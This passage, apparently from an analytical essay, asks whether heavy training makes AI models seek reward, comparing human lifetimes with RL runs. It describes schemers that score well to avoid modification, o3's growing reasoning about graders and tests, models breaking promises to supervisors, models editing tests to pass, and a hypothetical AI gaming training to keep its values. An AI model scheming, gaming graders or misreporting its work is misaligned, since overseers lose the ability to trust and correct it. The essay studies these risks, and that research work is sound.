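Other orderings reverse easily when the assumptions change. R1-Zero has more judged outcomes than a human lifetime if adults hear little feedback, but fewer if they hear as much as toddlers do. It uses less computation than a lifetime under most of Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing rate, but more under the central estimate if pretraining is included. The large run has between 0.95 and 42 times as many scored answers as a lifetime has dopamine transients, but if its episodes were a million tokens long, that range would fall to between 0.03 and 1.3. Which has more reward information depends on how many bits a prediction error carries, which no one has measured.

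The large run's lead in judged outcomes and compute also depends on its assumed budget. A developer could replace much of the guesswork by publishing how many answers its model learned from and how much compute it used on them.

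## Which quantity best measures how hard a learner has been optimized?

For the argument from intensity, a higher score on a good measure of optimization would predict a greater chance that reward-seeking wins out over a learner's other motives, whether the learner is a person or a machine. None of the four quantities compared so far does this. A better candidate is the extra reward a learner gets by thinking about reward, added up over all the different situations in which it learns. The effect of that extra reward also depends on how often the learner thought about reward to begin with. Nobody has measured either quantity in a person, and researchers have only begun to measure related quantities in AI models.

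### Hard cases for the four measures

Suppose one learner receives a billion rewards for pressing the same lever, and another makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 varied tasks. The first learner receives 1,000 times as many rewards, but needs only a habit of pressing the lever. The second seems more likely to develop a general interest in reward, because working out what scores well would help it in every task.

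Most of those rewards are not really reinforcement events, because they barely change the learner's expectation. If each reward is worth 1 and the learner moves its expectation a tenth of the way towards the reward after each press, the prediction errors are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Their total approaches 10, and the first 50 presses supply 99.5% of that.

Counting weight updates has the same flaw if every press triggers one. Learning compute is also a poor measure, because a lever-presser with a million times as many parameters would use a million times as much compute to learn the same habit. Reward information is a better measure. If one press in a million goes unrewarded, the rewards from a billion presses carry about 21,000 bits, while those from the million varied attempts carry up to a million. But a lever that rewarded presses at random half the time would supply a billion bits over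 the same billion presses and still teach only one habit.

Addictive drugs raise the opposite problem, because a few hundred doses can change what a person wants more than tens of thousands of meals do. In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that prediction errors could explain this. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, so the brain may be unable to cancel the signal by learning to expect the drug. If every dose adds an error of 1 that never shrinks, the errors from 1,000 doses total 1,000, while the total for a food worth the same would stop at 10. Later experiments on rats contradicted one of the model's predictions, but the model still shows how a few events could have a large effect.

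Learners can also learn a great deal before any reward arrives. In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food in it. Once food appeared at the end, these rats soon ran the maze as well as rats that had found food there from the first day. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) similarly reports that language models that explored without reward and then trained with it did slightly better at mathematics than models that trained with reward throughout. However, one larger model got worse at some tests of operating software under both methods. Still, a count of rewards leaves out the earlier learning that makes later rewards so effective.

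### How far has behaviour moved?

Instead of counting what goes into training, researchers can measure how far it has moved a learner's behaviour. The usual measure is *KL divergence*, which compares the trained policy π with the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum covers every possible answer *y*, and the result is in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy seldom gave. Suppose a model's success rate on the addition problem rises from 25% to 99%, and nothing else about its answers changes. Then

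KL = 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.25) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.75) ≈ 1.3 nats

Selection alone can produce such a shift. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and a scorer keeps the best one. Researchers commonly take the KL divergence of this procedure to be

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 nats when *n* is 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper limit. They give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many answers it writes, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.7 nats. For 1,000 answers the formula would give 5.9. In the addition example, keeping the best of 16 answers yields a right one 99% of the time, so the true figure is again 1.3 nats, not 1.8. The formula is more accurate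 when a model rarely writes the same answer twice and the scorer rarely gives ties.

Best-of-n can also spread a rare motive quickly. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in one attempt in 1,000, and those attempts always score best. If a developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate the best of 16 attempts, the share that reason about the grader would rise to 98% by the third round.

### Optimizing too hard for an imperfect score

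Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL divergence to study what happens when a model trains too hard against a flawed scorer. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgments, then optimized a language model for the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

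With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and β how quickly the scorer's flaws reduce that improvement. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives the highest gold score at *d* = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers. At *d* = 5 the gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

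Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of feedback to the picture. If people compare *M* pairs of answers and training may move the policy by at most *K* nats, the greatest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

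√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The formula comes from a simplified mathematical model, and it closely fitted the results of tests with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*, increasing *M* from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only 41%.

If the same rule held for judged outcomes in general, the large run's 4 billion outcomes would support a gain only 18% greater than a person's 8.9 million, even though there are 450 times as many. This is a loose illustration, since the result concerns a fixed set of comparisons and measures quality, not motives. But it shows that a 450-fold difference in counts need not produce a difference anywhere near that large in how the learners turn out.

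### Why KL divergence can't compare a person with a model

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A model could also start every answer with "Certainly", which would increase the divergence without increasing the reward.

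*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that a trained model's reasoning was about as predictable to the original model as the original model's own reasoning. Reinforcement learning had mainly changed a few critical points, such as where the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. Training a model to imitate another model's answers changed its text much more.

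KL divergence also handles variety badly, because researchers usually average it over situations. A learner that goes from pressing a lever 1% of the time to always pressing it has moved 4.6 nats in its only situation, while a learner that moves one nat in each of 10,000 tasks averages only one. KL divergence is also identical for two models that give the same answers in training, even if one aims to solve the problem and the other aims to get reward.

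A language model's starting policy is a saved file, which researchers can use to calculate the probability of any answer. A person has no comparable starting point. A newborn can't serve as one, because the probability that a newborn signs a lease is zero, which would make the divergence between the newborn's behavior and the adult's infinite. Much of the later change also comes from growing up and learning to see and talk, with no obvious connection to reward. Psychologists could compare someone's choices before and after an experience such as starting a job, but that would cover only a small part of a life.

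### Reward left uncollected

Optimization might instead mean how close a learner has come to the maximum reward it could get. A model that earns 78% of the available reward could still gain the other 22%, but once it earns the maximum, no new motive can increase its reward, however long training continues.

The pressure toward reward-seeking depends on how the learner could collect the remaining reward. Thinking about the grader helps if the grader accepts convincing wrong answers to the remaining problems, but not if those problems are simply too hard. Two models with the same 22% left could therefore face very different pressures.

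This measure supports premise 2, that a life supplies much less optimization than a training run, only if most people leave much of the reward they could obtain uncollected. The only evidence that they do is that they pass up a great deal of available pleasure, including drugs they could easily buy. It would be circular to infer from this restraint that their training was mild, and then to explain the restraint by the mild training. Avoiding this would require a separate estimate of the most reward a brain could obtain, which neuroscientists don't have.

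### A model of when reward-seeking wins

The toy model in *Physics of RL* drops total amounts and tracks quantities that concern reward-seeking directly. For each training environment, it describes the learner with three numbers:

- *Propensity*, p, is the share of attempts in which the learner reasons about how it will be graded.
- *Reward-seeking skill*, s, is its average reward in those attempts.
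- *Local skill*, c, is its average reward in all other attempts, where it relies on habits suited to that environment.

The learner's average reward is therefore

R = p × s + (1 − p) × c

The difference s − c is the *skill gap*. How s and c change depends on *learnability*, which is how quickly each responds to training, and *transfer*, which is how far a change in one environment carries over to others.

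Training pushes each number in whichever direction raises R. If we express propensity as log-odds, a scale that keeps p between 0 and 1, the push on it is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (s − c)

so grader-focused reasoning spreads when it scores better than habit, but spreads slowly while it is rare. The pushes on the two skills are proportional to p and 1 − p, because a learner improves an approach only by using it.

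Suppose p is 0.001, s is 0.6 and c is 0.5. Reasoning about the grader has an advantage of 0.1, so it starts to spread. But 99.9% of attempts improve local skill. In a single environment, the outcome depends on whether the reasoning becomes common before local skill passes 0.6. If local skill passes 0.6 first, the advantage turns negative and training begins to remove the reasoning.

More environments can change the relative speeds. If a share κ of each change carries over to every other environment, then training in N environments at once speeds that change up by a factor of

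1 + (N − 1) × κ

With 100 environments and complete transfer, the propensity to seek reward grows 100 times as fast as in one environment. If local habits hardly transfer, with κ at 0.01, they grow only twice as fast. Reward-seeking could then outpace local habits even if it would have developed more slowly than they did in any single environment.

The post's result doesn't depend on the length of training because the post assumes that training continues until nothing changes. Once a learner has mastered a lever, another billion presses don't change it. Adding different environments can change which side wins, so the threshold is a number of environments. By a rough calculation from the equations above, that number is proportional to how rare the reasoning is at the start. If 50 environments are just enough for a learner that initially uses the reasoning in one attempt in 1,000, a learner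 that initially uses it in one in 10,000 would need about 500. Length still matters for a run that stops early, since the side that is ahead at that point may not be the side that would have won.

The post cautions against taking the details of its model seriously. The model sorts all attempts into two kinds, treats reward-seeking as a single number and assumes that transfer from different environments adds up. The post suggests that reward-seeking would win more easily if ordinary skill also helped the grader-focused attempts. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely and is not reward-seeking. If ordinary problem-solving transfers as well as reasoning about graders does, variety speeds up both and may favour neither.

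Measured by variety, a human life doesn't look like mild training. A child learns from meals, games, quarrels, lessons and chores, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on four kinds of question with two rules for scoring them. The comparison is less clear for leading models, whose developers may use thousands of environments. The unit of variety is also unclear, because R1-Zero's training set contained four kinds of question or 80,000 questions, depending on what counts as different.

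### The learner's starting point

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, gives the starting point equal prominence. In their account, training strengthens a motive when the behaviour it causes earns reward, and three kinds of motive could all earn the maximum reward. A *reward-seeker* wants the reward or something closely tied to it. A *schemer* wants something else, such as long-term power, and scores well so that its developers will deploy it unchanged. A *kludge* is a collection of narrow motives that together happen to fit the training tasks.

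All three behave alike in training, so more reward for that behaviour can't by itself favour one over the others. Mallen and Shlegeris consider other influences, which they call implicit priors. Pretraining makes some motives more common than others. A network may need fewer parameters to represent one general motive than a hundred narrow ones. Speed could favour narrow motives, because a habit works without reasoning about graders.

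They also expect that the behaviour of even dangerously capable systems "won't have been optimized arbitrarily hard". Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some cheats that would have scored well, because they never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to Bayesian inference, in which the final odds depend on the starting odds as well as the evidence. If the same amount of selection makes reward-seeking 100 times as likely relative to its rivals in two learners, one that started at odds of 1 to 10 ends at 10 to 1, while one that started at 1 to 10,000 ends at 1 to 100.

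Experiments on ability support the view that the starting point matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that training mostly made a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. After progress seemed to have stopped, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, but this gain built on what the model could already do.

Mallen and Shlegeris agree that variety favours general motives. However, they think a developer might use only a handful of reward functions, such as a set of tests and one model of human preferences, in which case a separate motive for each could be enough. On this view, the variety that matters is in what earns reward, so 80,000 questions with one scoring rule may offer very little of it.

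### Does reward-seeking grow during training?

If the amount of reinforcement matters, reward-seeking should become more common as a training run proceeds. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's o3 model, which researchers examined at several points during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that the model became more likely to write in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. During such tests, it did so in 2% of samples early in this phase and 20.6% later, although it had not trained on alignment tasks. It also reasoned more about scoring and oversight in general, and searched more often for a grading program. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred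 in a test where the length of reasoning stayed about the same.

Its actions changed less than its reasoning. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about its plans and then has to give a safety board a copy. Its rate of misbehavior rose and fell during training, with no significant net change. Successful cheating also stayed very rare in the training environments. So the reasoning spread even though the model was seldom caught earning reward by cheating.

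What a model writes may not reflect what drives its behavior, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to change the model's beliefs instead. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. The first set claimed that OpenAI's graders reward finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second set swapped these preferences. Both copies were then given a task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and that they could finish only by breaking the promise. If graders' preferences don't affect the model's behavior, the copy trained on the first set should break the promise no more often than the copy trained on the second.

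| What the documents claimed | Promises broken, early in training | Promises broken, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Graders reward finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Graders reward honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

At four points in the run, the researchers repeated the procedure with harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across the 14 tests combined, the model increasingly sided with graders against users, leadership and European law. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two. The model's preferences changed little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

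This is the closest thing to a dose-response curve for reward-seeking, but it comes from one run of one model. It also can't show which measure of the dose matters, because episodes, updates, compute and reward information all increased together during the run, and the number of kinds of task the model had encountered probably did too. To separate these measures, researchers would have to train copies of a model on the same number of episodes but different numbers of environments, and no one seems to have published such an experiment.

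Other results suggest that the amount of training is a poor predictor on its own. Redwood Research trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks they could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's programming style followed graders' supposed wishes. The effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

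Further training can also reduce the behaviour. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a model is told to write one kind of number, odd or even, and given a hint that the other kind earns the reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version, sometimes despite a warning that people would review its reasoning if it did. The released o3, which had more training in total, followed the hint less often than the late version. The extra training targeted safety, so its rewards presumably favoured different behaviour. It may have changed the model's motives or taught it to recognize this kind of test, and the post attributes at least part of the effect to recognition.

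Readers of that post also disagreed about the late version's goal. One thought only a model that cared about immediate reward would cheat so openly, because a schemer would hide its intentions. The author replied that the model had not yet been trained to look well behaved, so even a schemer would have had little reason to hide them. On that view, the tests detect attention to reward but don't show whether reward is the goal.

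Results from other models mostly agree with o3's. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in all but one of its tests, reinforcement learning on reasoning made models more likely to exploit loopholes. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. But mentions of being tested don't increase with every new model. Forkast, a news site, reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of the earlier GPT-5.5.

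Researchers can control the dose directly in animals, and a large dose often fails to produce single-minded pursuit of reward. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues gave rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and sweetened water, and 94% preferred the water. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, which appeared even in rats whose cocaine use had been escalating. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats with a history of heavy methamphetamine use usually chose the company of another rat over the drug, though they would work hard for the drug when they had no alternative. How single-mindedly a rat seemed to pursue a drug depended on the available alternatives as well as on how many doses it had received.

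### Other explanations of human restraint

If the amount of reinforcement predicts motives so poorly, something else may explain human restraint. Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, attributes much of it to what the brain rewards. He proposes that one part of the brain's reward function, Approval Reward, responds to how other people feel about us. You get this reward when a friend seems pleased with what you are doing, and later also when you only imagine her reaction. Someone can therefore feel proud of returning a lost wallet even if nobody saw her find it.

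Byrnes thinks most artificial reward functions would not have this effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed a robot following the rules, he expects the robot would come to want her to notice it following the rules, and it might break them when she looked away. Approval Reward works differently because it depends partly on a person's own thoughts, so even planning to cheat a friend can feel bad.

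He estimates that this signal probably occurs thousands of times a day. At 2,000 a day, it would occur 58 million times in 80 years, more than six times the number of spoken judgments at a toddler's rate. If he is right, each of these events strengthens a concern for what friends would admire, and more reinforcement could make a person less inclined to live for pleasure. Premise 1, that enough optimization makes reward-seeking likely, would predict the opposite.

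The theory is still speculative, since Byrnes traces the signal to groups of cells in the hypothalamus whose role is a hypothesis. It helps explain why most people don't make drugs their main goal in life, but not why most don't do the same with praise. Byrnes counts status-seeking and avoiding blame among the effects of Approval Reward, and a person who pursues applause above all else is arguably a reward-seeker too.

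People with foresight can also avoid experiences that would change their values, which is how Turner explains why they usually decline to wirehead. In the discussion of his essay, the critic objected that avoidance would work only if reward and the original goal diverged in rare situations, such as an offer of heroin. When a grader slightly prefers confident-sounding answers, the two diverge in nearly every attempt, and the learner can't avoid every attempt. A model in training also has much less choice over its experiences than a person, because its developers select the tasks.

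Foresight could even make a learner pursue reward. Commenters imagined an AI that wants raspberries but gets more reward for blueberries. If training strengthens whatever thoughts came just before the reward, as the brain seems to, the AI should avoid blueberries so that it doesn't start to want them. If training instead keeps or discards the policy as a whole, the AI should collect as many blueberries as it can, so that training keeps its policy. Mallen and Shlegeris call this second strategy scheming. Wanting to protect its values could therefore lead an AI to seek rewards that a person with the same aim might avoid.

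The rats that turned down cocaine presumably weren't protecting their future values, so foresight can't be the only reason for restraint. Competing rewards may matter as much. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics, mainly heroin, during the Vietnam War. Only about one in 20 became addicted again during their first year at home. They had still taken all those earlier doses, but at home they had work, families and other things to want, and heroin was harder to get.
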